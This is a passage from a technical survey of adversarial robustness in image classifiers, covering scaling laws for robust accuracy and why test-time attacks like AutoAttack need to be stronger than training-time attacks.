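*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fits formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the computation spent on training and the quality of images from generative models. Using them to plan a larger training run raised the best CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack by about three points. The formulas also predict that matching human accuracy on AutoAttack's images, about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. People misclassify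 the other 10% because those perturbed images no longer look like their original class. For those images, the problem is the perturbation set, and a better inner maximizer would only find more mislabelled images to train on.

### Strength for training and strength for testing

The ablations show how strong an attack needs to be for training, but they provide little evidence about how strong it needs to be for testing. If a training attack misses the worst perturbation of an image, the weight gradient for that batch is slightly less useful, and the attack runs on that image again in the next epoch. If this happens during testing, the image is counted as robust in the published result.

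Gonçalves and colleagues train against ten-step PGD and test with AutoAttack, which is still the usual practice in 2026. Their ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training kept 49.12% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 47.51% under 100 steps and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Strengthening the test thus lowered measured accuracy by almost five points, about ten times the change Gowal and colleagues saw from their last increase in training steps. The A3 module appeared to add 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but added only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

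The error can be even larger when the training loss happens to make the network do especially well against the test attack. Gowal and colleagues trained a very large network with MART and extra data, and it scored 71.08% against 20-step PGD but 60.63% against their stronger mixture of attacks.

For testing, the choice of objective matters more than the number of steps. Robey and colleagues ran BETA for 30 steps from one start on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks and came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time. AutoAttack's own targeted attack, also limited to 30 steps, did as well or slightly better on all nine, so BETA's results come from targeting each wrong class rather than from anything else in its design.

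Even AutoAttack often stops before its gradient search has finished. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 ImageNet images, and recorded the step at which each run found its highest loss. That step varied widely between images and often came after AutoAttack's default limit. Some runs might have improved further with even more steps. Liang and colleagues warn that poor inner solutions could also mislead the weight updates during training, but the step ablations suggest that this has little effect on the trained network past about ten steps on CIFAR-10.
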